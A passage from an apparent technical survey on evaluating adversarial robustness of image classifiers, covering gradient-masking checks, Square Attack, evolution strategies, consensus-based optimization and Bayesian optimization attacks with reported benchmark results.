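SPSA is half a point ahead of PGD on each of the first two defenses. All of Gomes's figures are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test set of 200 images, so the lead is probably one image on each defense. An evaluator who took the agreement between the two attacks as confirmation would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 34 points on the first defense and 28 on the second.

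The test fails in another way on the network with clipped updates. SPSA does much worse than PGD, which under the rule indicates no masking, yet PGD overstates the robust accuracy by 11.5 points. SPSA was too weak to reveal this error. Gomes used 256 samples and 15 iterations, a small fraction of the 2018 settings, and a larger run might have exposed more of the errors in all three masked networks.

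The near-tie on the first two defenses was itself a warning. On the nine other published defenses that Gomes tested, this small SPSA run did 2.5 to 12.5 points worse than PGD, so matching PGD suggests that PGD was having unusual trouble. Two cheaper tests point the same way:

- Doubling ε to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by 26 to 34 points on the nine other defenses, but by only 3.5 points on Adversarial Interpolation and 6 on Feature Scatter.
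- With no limit on the perturbation, an attack can turn any image into uniform gray, so accuracy should reach zero. PGD without a limit left 4% on Adversarial Interpolation. Feature Scatter passed this test.

### A check on kernel machines

Most evidence about gradient masking comes from neural networks. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, applied the check to kernel machines, an older family of classifiers. A kernel machine scores an image by its similarity to each training image, measured by a fixed function called a kernel. This is slow with many training images, so a random feature classifier approximates the kernel with a large set of randomly drawn waves.

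SPSA did worse than PGD on almost every type of model, and Yadav and colleagues concluded that these models did not mask their gradients. For a random feature classifier based on the Gaussian kernel, tested on Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) at 8/255, accuracy was 42.9% under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

The exception was the random feature classifier based on the Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one such model had 89.4% accuracy on clean images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was 84.6% against PGD and 30.1% against SPSA. At 40/255, it was 71.2% against PGD and 8.1% against SPSA. If evaluated with PGD alone, this model would have looked like one of the most robust in the study.

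Yadav and colleagues attribute the gap to the frequencies of the random waves. The Laplacian version draws these frequencies from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely large values fairly often. High-frequency waves make the gradient uninformative, like the ripples in the one-variable example. The Gaussian version also draws some large frequencies, but PGD can recover from the bad gradients over several steps. This explanation fits the results, although Yadav and colleagues say the behavior of the Laplacian models needs further theoretical work.

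For the other models, the evidence against gradient masking is stronger where SPSA came closer to PGD. On KMNIST at 40/255, a support vector machine (a type of kernel machine) with the Laplacian kernel kept 69.2% accuracy under SPSA and 11.4% under PGD, so SPSA was too weak there to detect moderate masking. The comparison is more informative at small ε, where accuracy under the two attacks differed by only a few percentage points.

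### Randomized models

Randomness in the model disrupts SPSA as well as PGD. The two queries for each vector, at x + c·vᵢ and x − c·vᵢ, make separate random draws, so their difference includes noise unrelated to the change in the image. SPSA divides that difference by 2c, which amplifies the noise when c is small. If the loss on a fixed image varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two passes has a standard deviation of about 0.14. With c = 0.01, the noise in each slope estimate has a standard deviation of about 7. A larger c reduces this noise, but the estimate captures less of the loss's local shape.

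Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks, but thought this might change as the attacks improved. Models that reveal only thresholded scores also hinder these attacks, because small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. For those models, they suggest attacks that need only the predicted label, which take many more queries.

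If SPSA does worse than PGD on a randomized model, that does not show that PGD's gradients are sound. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to a single draw and confirming that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Fixing the draw also makes SPSA usable, because the two queries it compares share the same randomness and the extra noise cancels. The evaluator can then restore the randomness gradually and average the gradient over several draws at each step. In the 2018 study, Uesato and colleagues used gradients sampled over the random resizing and padding to cut that defense's accuracy from 36% to 1%, without any gradient-free attack.

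## Random search and evolutionary attacks

SPSA and NES use their queries to estimate a gradient, which they then follow much as PGD does. Random search instead changes the image at random, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss went up. The method dates from the 1960s. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) made it work on images with thousands of pixel values by restricting which random changes the attack tries, and it is the gradient-free member of AutoAttack. Evolutionary attacks also propose random changes, and most of them use the successful ones to decide what to try next.

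### Square Attack step by step

The attack needs only the model's scores, from which it computes the margin loss. Under an L-infinity limit, for an image of w by w pixels, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, add +ε or −ε to each color channel, with random signs, and query the model.
2. Compute the side length h of a square, which is the whole number closest to √(p·w²). Here p is the fraction of the image's pixels to change.
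3. Place the square at a random position. For each color channel, draw one sign and set the perturbation everywhere in the square to +ε or −ε.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range and query the model. Keep the new image if its loss is higher than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Stop if the model mislabels the image or the queries have run out. If not, return to step 2.

The fraction p shrinks on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and the schedule scales with the budget. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels and a starting p of 0.05, the squares shrink from 50 pixels across to 3. Shrinking the squares serves the same purpose as shrinking the step size in a gradient attack.

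The starting p is the only setting to tune, and the attack is not very sensitive to it. On an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed fewer than 140 queries on average for every value tried from 0.0125 to 0.4.

### Why squares, and why on the boundary

Except at pixels affected by clipping, every entry of every candidate perturbation is +ε or −ε, which makes the candidate a corner of the perturbation set. When the loss is linear in the perturbation, its maximum is at a corner, as derived earlier. Andriushchenko and colleagues also observed that successful L-infinity perturbations on real networks usually have nearly all their entries at ±ε. Searching only corners reduces the problem to choosing signs and avoids querying perturbations that use only part of the limit.

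Under an L2 limit, the attack can't change each pixel independently because the limit applies to the perturbation's total length. The L2 version therefore picks two windows at random, sets the perturbation in one to zero, and uses the freed length to enlarge the perturbation in the other. The total length stays at ε until the final clipping.

The square shape suits convolutional networks. Their first layer slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. Changing pixels by ε can shift that sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the changed pixels, so the largest shift is possible where the changed region covers the whole filter. Of all shapes with a given number of pixels, a square covers the filter at the most positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square covers it at 16 positions, a 3 by 12 strip at 10, and 36 scattered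 pixels at none.

Using one sign per color channel helps because neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients. In a 10 by 10 block of pixel values whose gradients are all 1, moving every value from −ε to +ε raises the loss by 200ε to first order. If each value instead moves by 2ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the average size of the net change is about 16ε.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on the undefended ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Every variant broke every image, so only the average number of queries differed:

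| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 |
| Square | One per channel | Uniform noise | 91 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 |

The argument about filters relies on each filter covering adjacent pixels. The attack still succeeded on every image against three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and needed 48 to 86 queries on average.

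### Where Square Attack found errors that PGD missed

The clearest gains over PGD came on models with masked gradients. One published defense averages the model's output over random points around the image. With perturbations of up to 8/255, PGD left it with 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet. Square Attack reduced these figures to 15.8% and 0.4%.

The next table gives robust accuracy on five other models or settings. Logit pairing and logit squeezing are defenses that add a penalty on the logits during training. The MNIST network in the top row is the one Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained against L-infinity changes, but the attacks here use L2 changes.

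| Model and limit | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST, L2 at 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 restarts) | 16.7% |
| Logit pairing, MNIST, L-infinity at 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000) | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, L-infinity at 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000) | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10, L-infinity at 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100) | 0.2% |
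| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, L-infinity at 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100) | 7.2% |

Square Attack beat a single PGD run in every row, but it beat heavily restarted PGD in only two. On the logit defenses, PGD could find most of the errors by following gradients from the right starting point, so Square Attack's main advantage there was that it needed no restarts. In the top row, PGD was still 43 points behind Square Attack after 100 restarts.

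Three other gradient-free query attacks in that row did no better than a single PGD run, leaving accuracy at 80.1%, 87.6% and 95.9%. The weakest, SignHunter, searches only the corners of a cube that fits inside the L2 ball, so it misses most of the allowed perturbations.

Square Attack improved little on gradient-based attacks against adversarially trained models when the perturbation limit matched the one used in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times with 20,000 queries each, up to a million queries per image, on two MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. It reduced the robust accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.25%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 88.13%. For a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, Square Attack reduced the lowest known robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%, a net 75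 more misclassified images out of 10,000.

Square Attack climbs the margin loss, so when it beats PGD on cross-entropy, the loss may account for part of the difference.

### Evolution strategies

Square Attack is close to the simplest evolution strategy, the (1+1)-ES. In each round of the (1+1)-ES, one parent produces one child by adding Gaussian noise of scale σ, and the better of the two becomes the next parent. The main difference is that Square Attack changes its step size on a fixed schedule, while the (1+1)-ES adjusts σ by the one-fifth rule. Under this rule, σ grows if more than a fifth of recent children beat their parents, since the steps are then probably too small, and shrinks if fewer do.

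A simple implementation doubles σ after each success and divides it by 2^(1/4) after each failure. If a fraction q of children succeed, the average change in log₂ σ per round is

q − (1 − q)/4,

which is zero when q = 1/5.

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, adapted evolutionary methods to an L-infinity limit by writing the perturbation as δ = ε·tanh(τ) and searching over τ, which can take any value. The best δ usually has entries at or near ±ε, where τ is infinite or very large in magnitude, so this favors search methods that can take very large steps. They found that the (1+1)-ES worked better with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces huge values, than with Gaussian noise.

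The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns which directions to search. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw a population of candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C.
2. Query the model on each candidate and rank the candidates by loss.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, with weights that depend only on rank.
4. Change C so that the directions of successful moves become more likely, and adjust σ according to whether recent moves of m pointed the same way.

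CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates by loss, so applying an increasing function to the loss doesn't change the search. Oversized logits, which can make PGD on cross-entropy fail, therefore have no effect on a search that ranks candidates by margin loss. The (1+1)-ES and Square Attack share this property because they only check which of two losses is higher.

CMA-ES needs a lot of memory and computation in high dimension. For d pixel values, the covariance matrix C has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so C would have 11.3 billion entries and take up about 45 gigabytes at four bytes each. To draw candidates, the algorithm also needs a square root of C, which is slower still to compute. A diagonal version stores one variance per pixel value, so its memory and computation grow only in proportion to d, but it can't learn that two pixel values should change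 together.

### Tiling the image

Another way to reduce computation is to search over fewer values. Tiling divides the image into square blocks and gives every pixel in a block the same perturbation. With a grid of 32 by 32 blocks, each covering 7 by 7 pixels, an ImageNet image has only 3,072 unknowns, the same as a CIFAR-10 image, and C has 4.7 million entries. Tiling rules out perturbations that vary within a block, but neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which limits the loss. Square Attack avoids this restriction by placing its squares anywhere and shrinking them over time.

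Meunier and colleagues combined tiling with evolution strategies in 2019. On Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network, CMA-ES succeeded on 99.2% of images within 10,000 queries and used 630 on average, 90 fewer than the previous best attack. In targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label, it succeeded on every image within 100,000 queries and used 6,662 on average. Square Attack soon lowered these averages to 197 and 4,584. Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random tiled pattern, without any search, often fooled undefended networks, so a high success rate against such networks is weak evidence of a good search method.

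*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three strategies on undefended ImageNet networks, using the 32 by 32 grid and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates.

| Network and setting | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ε = 0.05 | 80.2% | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| Inception v3, ε = 0.05 | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
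| ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES performed best on every task, and its lead was larger on the harder ones. The results on the easy tasks are not very informative, because the median attack on VGG-16 took only three queries with all three methods. NES was also at a disadvantage because it ran with a population of one, so each gradient estimate relied on a single random vector, while CMA-ES ranked 25 candidates per generation.

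### Genetic algorithms, swarms and consensus

Other evolutionary attacks keep a population of perturbations from one round to the next. A genetic algorithm picks parents, favoring those with a high loss, builds each child by taking some entries from one parent and the rest from the other, and then changes a few entries at random. GenAttack is the best-known example. Particle swarm optimization gives each candidate a velocity and pulls it toward the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has visited. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) cites a particle swarm attack with a reported success rate of 99.6% on CIFAR-10.

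Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven off-the-shelf optimizers:

- a genetic algorithm
- four versions of differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones
- the Grey Wolf Optimizer, which moves a population toward its best members
- INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages of others

All seven optimizers kept their default settings, with a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, for at most 250,000 queries per run. The targets were both undefended: a CIFAR-10 network and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. The objective was cross-entropy minus α times the squared length of the perturbation.

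At a perturbation limit of ε = 0.01, no optimizer succeeded on more than 5.2% of the CIFAR-10 images or on any ImageNet image. Success rates were high only at 0.1 and 0.2, which are about 3 and 6 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. At 0.2, the genetic algorithm reached 97.4% on CIFAR-10, and several optimizers reached 100% on ImageNet.

With no penalty (α = 0), the recorded count to the first success on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.0 for every optimizer that had any successes. The successes therefore came from the random starting points, and the search that followed added none. A small penalty (α = 0.1) raised the genetic algorithm's success rate at ε = 0.1 from 24.7% to 61.0%. Since ε already limits the size of the perturbation, an optimizer that needs such a penalty to find errors is probably poorly suited to the task at its default settings.

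The sample was also small, apparently 77 images for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, since the success rates are multiples of 1/77 and 1/20. Zarzecki and Arabas included neither PGD nor Square Attack, so their results can't show whether any of the seven optimizers finds errors that those attacks miss. The optimizers probably struggled more because of the high dimension of the search than because of the choice of evolutionary algorithm. At ε = 0.01, Qiu and colleagues broke 83.5% of images using CMA-ES with a 32 by 32 grid and 10,000 queries, while the seven optimizers searched all 150,528 values with 25 times the budget and broke none. This comparison is rough because the networks differ.

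Consensus-based optimization (CBO) is a newer population method. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, applied it to image classifiers. If candidate xₙ has loss Lₙ, the consensus point is the weighted average

c = Σ xₙ·exp(αLₙ) / Σ exp(αLₙ),

where α now controls how strongly the average favors candidates with a high loss. With α = 1, a candidate whose loss is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. Each candidate then moves according to

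xₙ ← xₙ − a(xₙ − c) + b(xₙ − c)·ξₙ,

where a and b are constants and ξₙ is fresh Gaussian noise, multiplied in entry by entry. The middle term pulls the candidate toward the consensus, and the last term makes it explore. Because the noise is proportional to the distance from c, exploration dies down as the candidates converge.

If the candidates instead jump straight to c and then spread out with noise of a fixed size, the method becomes consensus hopping. Roith and colleagues proved that, for a smooth loss and infinitely many samples, both consensus hopping and NES approximate ordinary gradient steps. Their experiments are consistent with this. In targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05, NES, consensus hopping and CBO all succeeded on every image, but NES needed 1,823 queries on average and consensus hopping 1,833, while CBO needed 494.

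CBO still needed fewer queries than NES in untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a coarse grid, averaging 140 to 417 against 729 to 1,388. NES failed on at most 1.6% of images in these attacks, compared with 5% to 13% in the 2021 comparison at the same ε, so much of CMA-ES's lead over NES in that comparison may have come from the settings.

CBO lost its advantage on harder tasks. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 100,000 queries, CBO failed on 3.5% of images and NES on 1.7%. Under an L2 limit of 3, with perturbations built from low-frequency patterns, CBO succeeded on 20% to 39% of ImageNet images, while NES succeeded on 69% to 96%.

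Roith and colleagues also replaced CBO's Gaussian noise with random squares. This cut CBO's average query count on ResNet-50 to 96, but Square Attack needed only 73.

### Adversarially trained models

Nearly all of the evolutionary results above come from undefended models. Adversarially trained models are much harder for query attacks. Roith and colleagues gave CBO a million queries per image on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.3. The figures they list for robust accuracy are:

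| Attack | Uses gradients? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | Yes | 88.0% |
| Square Attack | No | 88.25% |
| CBO | No | 88.53% |
| PGD | Yes | 89.62% |

CBO and Square Attack both beat PGD by more than a point, but neither beat the strongest gradient-based attack. Roith and colleagues gave PGD less computation than CBO used for its million queries, so a longer PGD run might close the gap.

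Part of the difficulty is that each Square Attack query gives the search only one bit of feedback, whether to keep or discard a square, whereas one gradient evaluation gives a slope for every pixel value. A corner of the L-infinity set for a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 signs, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries. On an undefended model, so many corners cause errors that a few bits are enough. The median Square Attack on the undefended VGG-16 succeeded with its first query, the random stripes. Adversarial training leaves far fewer corners that work, so the search needs much more information to find one.

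In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 attacks that don't use the target model's gradients against eight defenses on ImageNet, with ε = 4/255. Even the most advanced of these attacks had little success against simple adversarially trained models, and models that were more robust to AutoAttack were also more robust to these attacks. On undefended networks at the same ε, Square Attack had failed on only 0.3% to 5.4% of images.

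The most striking drop Djilani and colleagues report is for a transfer attack called LGV, whose success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020. Another attack, BASES, uses queries to adjust how it combines several substitute models. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the substitutes were themselves robust. Robust substitutes matter to an attacker who can't see the target's weights, but an evaluator who has the weights can compute the model's own gradients and doesn't need substitutes.

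## Bayesian optimization when few queries are allowed

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of the loss to the results of all queries so far and uses that model to choose the next perturbation. Square Attack, by contrast, keeps only the best perturbation found so far. Fitting the model takes much more computation than proposing a perturbation at random, so Bayesian optimization suits an attacker who can make only a few hundred queries, for example against an online service that charges for each one.

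### How it works

1. Query the classifier on a few random perturbations and record the losses.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the recorded losses. For any perturbation, it gives a predicted loss and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Find the perturbation that scores highest on an acquisition rule, which combines the prediction and the uncertainty. This search needs no queries because it uses only the fitted model.
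4. Query the classifier there and add the result to the record. Stop if the label is wrong or the queries have run out, and otherwise return to step 2.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown loss as a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(δ, δ′) states how closely the losses at two perturbations should agree. All the attacks in this section use the Matérn-5/2 kernel or offer it as the default:

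k = (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3)·exp(−√5·r),

where r is the distance between the two perturbations divided by a length scale. The kernel is 1 at r = 0, 0.52 at r = 1 and 0.14 at r = 2. Step 2 sets the length scale to the value that makes the recorded losses most probable.

Suppose the attack has queried δ₁ to δₙ and stored the losses in a list y. Let K be the n by n matrix of kernel values between those perturbations, and k(δ) the list of kernel values between a new perturbation δ and each of them. If the model starts from a mean of zero, its prediction and variance at δ are

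- μ(δ) = k(δ)ᵀ K⁻¹ y
- σ²(δ) = k(δ, δ) − k(δ)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(δ)

One common acquisition rule, the upper confidence bound, is

a(δ) = μ(δ) + β·σ(δ),

where a larger β favors perturbations unlike those already tried. Take a single recorded loss of 1, β = 3, and two candidates whose kernel values with the recorded point are 0.8 and 0.1. The near candidate has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so it scores 2.6. The far candidate has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.99, so it scores about 3.1 and gets the next query. If the recorded loss had been 2, the near candidate would have won, 3.4 to 3.2. Another rule, expected improvement, scores a candidate by the average amount by which it would beat the best loss so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

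### The trouble with raw pixels

Computing K⁻¹ exactly takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of queries. Going from 200 queries to the 5,000 that AutoAttack allows Square Attack multiplies that time by 15,625, and the attack repeats the calculation as it makes new queries.

The model also predicts poorly in thousands of dimensions. If two CIFAR-10 perturbations have 3,072 independent random entries between −1 and 1, the distance between them is about 45, give or take 1%. Nearly all random queries are therefore about equally far apart, so their kernel values don't show which ones are informative about a new point. The queries also cover few directions, since 200 queries span at most 200 of the 3,072 dimensions.

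Bayesian optimization can search all the pixels, but this is less effective than searching a smaller space. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on undefended ImageNet networks with up to 1,000 queries per image. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, ordinary Bayesian optimization succeeded on 77.5% of images when it searched all the pixels and 86.7% when it searched a smaller space. The gain was smaller on Inception v3 (89.2% to 94.1%) and MobileNet-v2 (97.8% to 98.2%).

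### Searching a coarse perturbation

The usual remedy is to search over a low-resolution perturbation and scale it up to image size, as in tiling. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, tried grids with 48 to 972 values on ImageNet. The largest has 18 by 18 cells and three color channels, so on a 224 by 224 image each cell covers a block about 12 pixels wide. On MNIST, smaller grids beat a search over all 784 pixels, although a grid of nine values did worse because it excluded too many useful perturbations.

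For an L2 limit, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) instead builds the perturbation from waves. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, and the attack uses only the slowly varying ones. The inverse Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, just as copying a value across a block preserves the largest entry, so the attack can enforce either limit in the small space.

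On ResNet-50, the pattern matched to the distance limit worked better. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, attacks using blocks succeeded on 67.5% of images and attacks using waves on 59.2%. Under an L2 limit of 20, waves succeeded on 66.7% and blocks on 59.5%.

### Budgets of 100 to 200 queries

The 2019 attack starts from five random perturbations, then chooses queries by expected improvement to maximize the margin between log-probabilities. Shukla and colleagues ran it on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05 and compared it with NES, Bandits and Parsimonious, three other attacks that use the model's scores. Bandits improves on NES by reusing earlier gradient estimates and assuming that nearby pixels have similar gradients. Parsimonious treats the problem as discrete and solves it by local search. The table gives each attack's success rate within 200 queries, with the average number of queries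 per successful attack in parentheses.

| Undefended network | NES | Bandits | Parsimonious | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.2% (152) | 56.6% (44) | 72.3% (79) | 74.2% (17) |
| Inception v3 | 20.3% (152) | 66.4% (40) | 70.8% (80) | 81.6% (13) |
| VGG-16 | 16.4% (152) | 62.1% (45) | 60.2% (84) | 63.0% (22) |

The Bayesian attack had the highest success rate on all three networks, but on two of them it led the next best attack by less than two percentage points. Its advantage was clearer in the number of queries it used. NES was at a disadvantage because it makes queries in batches of 100, so it could take only two steps. Above 1,000 queries, Parsimonious and Bandits both did better than the Bayesian attack.

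On every network, the median successful attack took six queries, five of them random, so at least half of the successes needed at most one query chosen by the Gaussian process. Many of these images were probably easy, since a single random tiled pattern often fools an undefended network. The 2019 comparison did not include random coarse patterns as a control, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the Gaussian process and how much from the coarse grid.

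### When the model returns only a label

The 2021 attack uses only the predicted label. Its objective is −1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. Because the attack stops at the first 0, every value it fits is −1, and the Gaussian process gives no information about which directions raise the loss. The acquisition rule is left with only the uncertainty, which is lowest near earlier queries, so it spreads the queries out over a small search space.

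Spacing out the guesses worked well on undefended networks. With at most 1,000 queries and ε = 0.05, the Bayesian attack broke 67.5% of images on ResNet-50, 44.3% on Inception v3 and 78.5% on VGG-16, averaging 34 to 72 queries per success. The best baseline, Sign-OPT, broke 10.3%, 7.5% and 15.9%. Sign-OPT needs many queries because it searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. Shukla and colleagues noted that existing label-only attacks could come close to the Bayesian attack's success rate with 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

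Part of the lead came from the smaller search space. The label-only study also gave Sign-OPT the low-frequency waves, in a test at an L2 limit of 20 with 1,000 queries:

| Undefended network | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with low-frequency waves | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Inception v3 | 22.8% | 34.8% | 39.9% |
| VGG-16 | 60.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Changing the search space alone closed 54% of the gap on ResNet-50, 70% on Inception v3 and 90% on VGG-16. The Bayesian attack still used far fewer queries per success, about 50 to 70 compared with more than 900.

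### Starting from another model's loss

The attacker may also have the weights of a substitute model, called a surrogate here. Cheng and colleagues used the surrogate's loss f′ as the starting mean of the Gaussian process, in place of zero. Their method, P-BO, predicts

μ(δ) = λ·f′(δ) + k(δ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − λy′),

where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the queried perturbations and λ is a weight. The Gaussian process then has to learn only the difference between the two models' losses. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian optimization.

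A poor surrogate can make the search worse. Cheng and colleagues proved an upper bound on the search's total shortfall from the best loss. With λ = 1, which trusts the surrogate fully, the bound grows in proportion to the size of f − f′, where f is the target's loss and f′ is the surrogate's. Suppose both losses are linear, with weight vectors w and w′ of length 1. Then f − f′ is smaller than f only if w·w′ exceeds 0.5, and for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions w·w′ is typically about 0.02. If w·w′ is 0.3, the squared size of the function the model has to learn is 1 without the surrogate, 1.4 with λ = 1, and 0.91 with λ = 0.3.

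P-BO therefore refits λ at every step, choosing the value that makes the recorded losses most probable. For a fixed kernel, that value is

λ = (y′ᵀ K⁻¹ y) / (y′ᵀ K⁻¹ y′),

which is close to zero when the two lists of losses are unrelated. After five steps, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, where the surrogate and the targets were less alike.

On three undefended CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a cap of 1,000 queries per image, P-BO found adversarial examples for every image using 14 to 19 queries on average, ten of them random. Ordinary Bayesian optimization succeeded on at least 99.6% of images with an average of 81 to 93 queries, and Square Attack succeeded on about 94% to 95% with roughly 200.

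The surrogate helped less on ImageNet. The next table gives success rates within 1,000 queries, with average queries per success in parentheses. The three Bayesian versions search a reduced space.

| Undefended network | Square Attack | No surrogate | Surrogate, λ = 1 | Surrogate, fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 76.8% (194) | 94.1% (104) | 85.4% (182) | 94.4% (81) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% (95) | 98.2% (102) | 86.8% (193) | 98.8% (94) |
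| ViT-B/16 | 71.0% (188) | 86.7% (170) | 67.5% (236) | 88.2% (148) |

Trusting the surrogate fully lowered the success rate by 9 to 19 points. Fitting λ removed that harm, but compared with using no surrogate, it raised the success rate by at most 1.5 points and used 8 to 23 fewer queries.

Cheng and colleagues also attacked three vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. They used 120 captioned photographs, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a fourth model, MiniGPT-4, as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if the model's caption no longer named the main object or anything similar.

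| Target | No surrogate | Surrogate, fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| VPGTrans | 45.8% | 96.7% |

Successful attacks with a surrogate averaged 13 to 27 queries. Each photograph is worth 0.8 points, so the gains are much larger than the noise.

### Local models in 2026

Newer work tries to make the Gaussian process useful in higher dimensions by modeling the loss only near the current point. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses the fact that a Gaussian process over a function also implies a Gaussian distribution over its gradient. The attack makes five queries at the points that most reduce uncertainty about the gradient at the current point. It then moves in the direction with the largest expected improvement, averaged only over the cases where that direction helps.

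The experiments tested 784 pixel values on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 1,024 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, both on undefended networks. GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. Standard Bayesian optimization needed 1,589 and 2,563, not far below random sampling at 1,971 and 3,222, which illustrates how little a global model learns in about 1,000 dimensions.

These baselines look weak, however. The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.2 is more than six times the 8/255 at which Cheng and colleagues' ordinary Bayesian optimization averaged 81 to 93 queries and Square Attack about 200. The comparison is rough because the networks and search spaces differ, but it gives no reason to expect GRAPE to beat Square Attack, which Suwandi and Yin did not run. Fitting the model also made GRAPE slower, at about 0.44 seconds per MNIST query compared with about 0.03 for random sampling.

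A Bayesian optimization attack searches for one adversarial example, whereas *ATLAS-AL* (2026) chooses queries that reduce the error of a global model describing whole sets of the target's adversarial examples.

### Adversarially trained models

Among these studies, only Cheng and colleagues tested adversarially trained models. They attacked three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with up to 1,000 queries, always using another adversarially trained network as the surrogate. The figures are success rates.

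| Target | Square Attack | No surrogate | Surrogate, fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2020 network | 13.2% | 26.1% | 36.2% |
| TRADES network (2019) | 15.0% | 23.7% | 33.9% |
| A 2021 network | 11.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |

Even without a surrogate, Bayesian optimization found 1.6 to 2 times as many errors as Square Attack, a larger lead than on most undefended networks. This is good evidence that it works well with few queries. It doesn't show that the method finds errors PGD misses, because the comparison included no gradient-based attack on the target. The comparison also allowed only 1,000 queries, a fifth of what Square Attack can use in AutoAttack.

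With the surrogate, the median successful attack took 11 queries, ten of them random. At least half of the successes therefore needed only one query chosen by the model, so they were close to plain transfer attacks from one robust network to another.

### When gradients are available

An evaluator who has the model's weights gains little from Bayesian optimization. The computation needed for 200 queries is enough for about 100 gradient evaluations, or one standard APGD run. These studies also do not support using the method to check for gradient masking, since none of them tested it on a model known to mask its gradients. Square Attack and SPSA have been used against such models.

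P-BO chooses each query by running 50 steps of PGD on the acquisition rule, and each step needs the surrogate's gradient. For an evaluator, the best surrogate is the target itself. Then f′ equals f, so the Gaussian process has no difference left to model and the β used in the proof falls to zero. The acquisition rule becomes the target's loss, so choosing the first query amounts to an ordinary PGD attack.

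## Adaptive, momentum and conjugate-gradient steps

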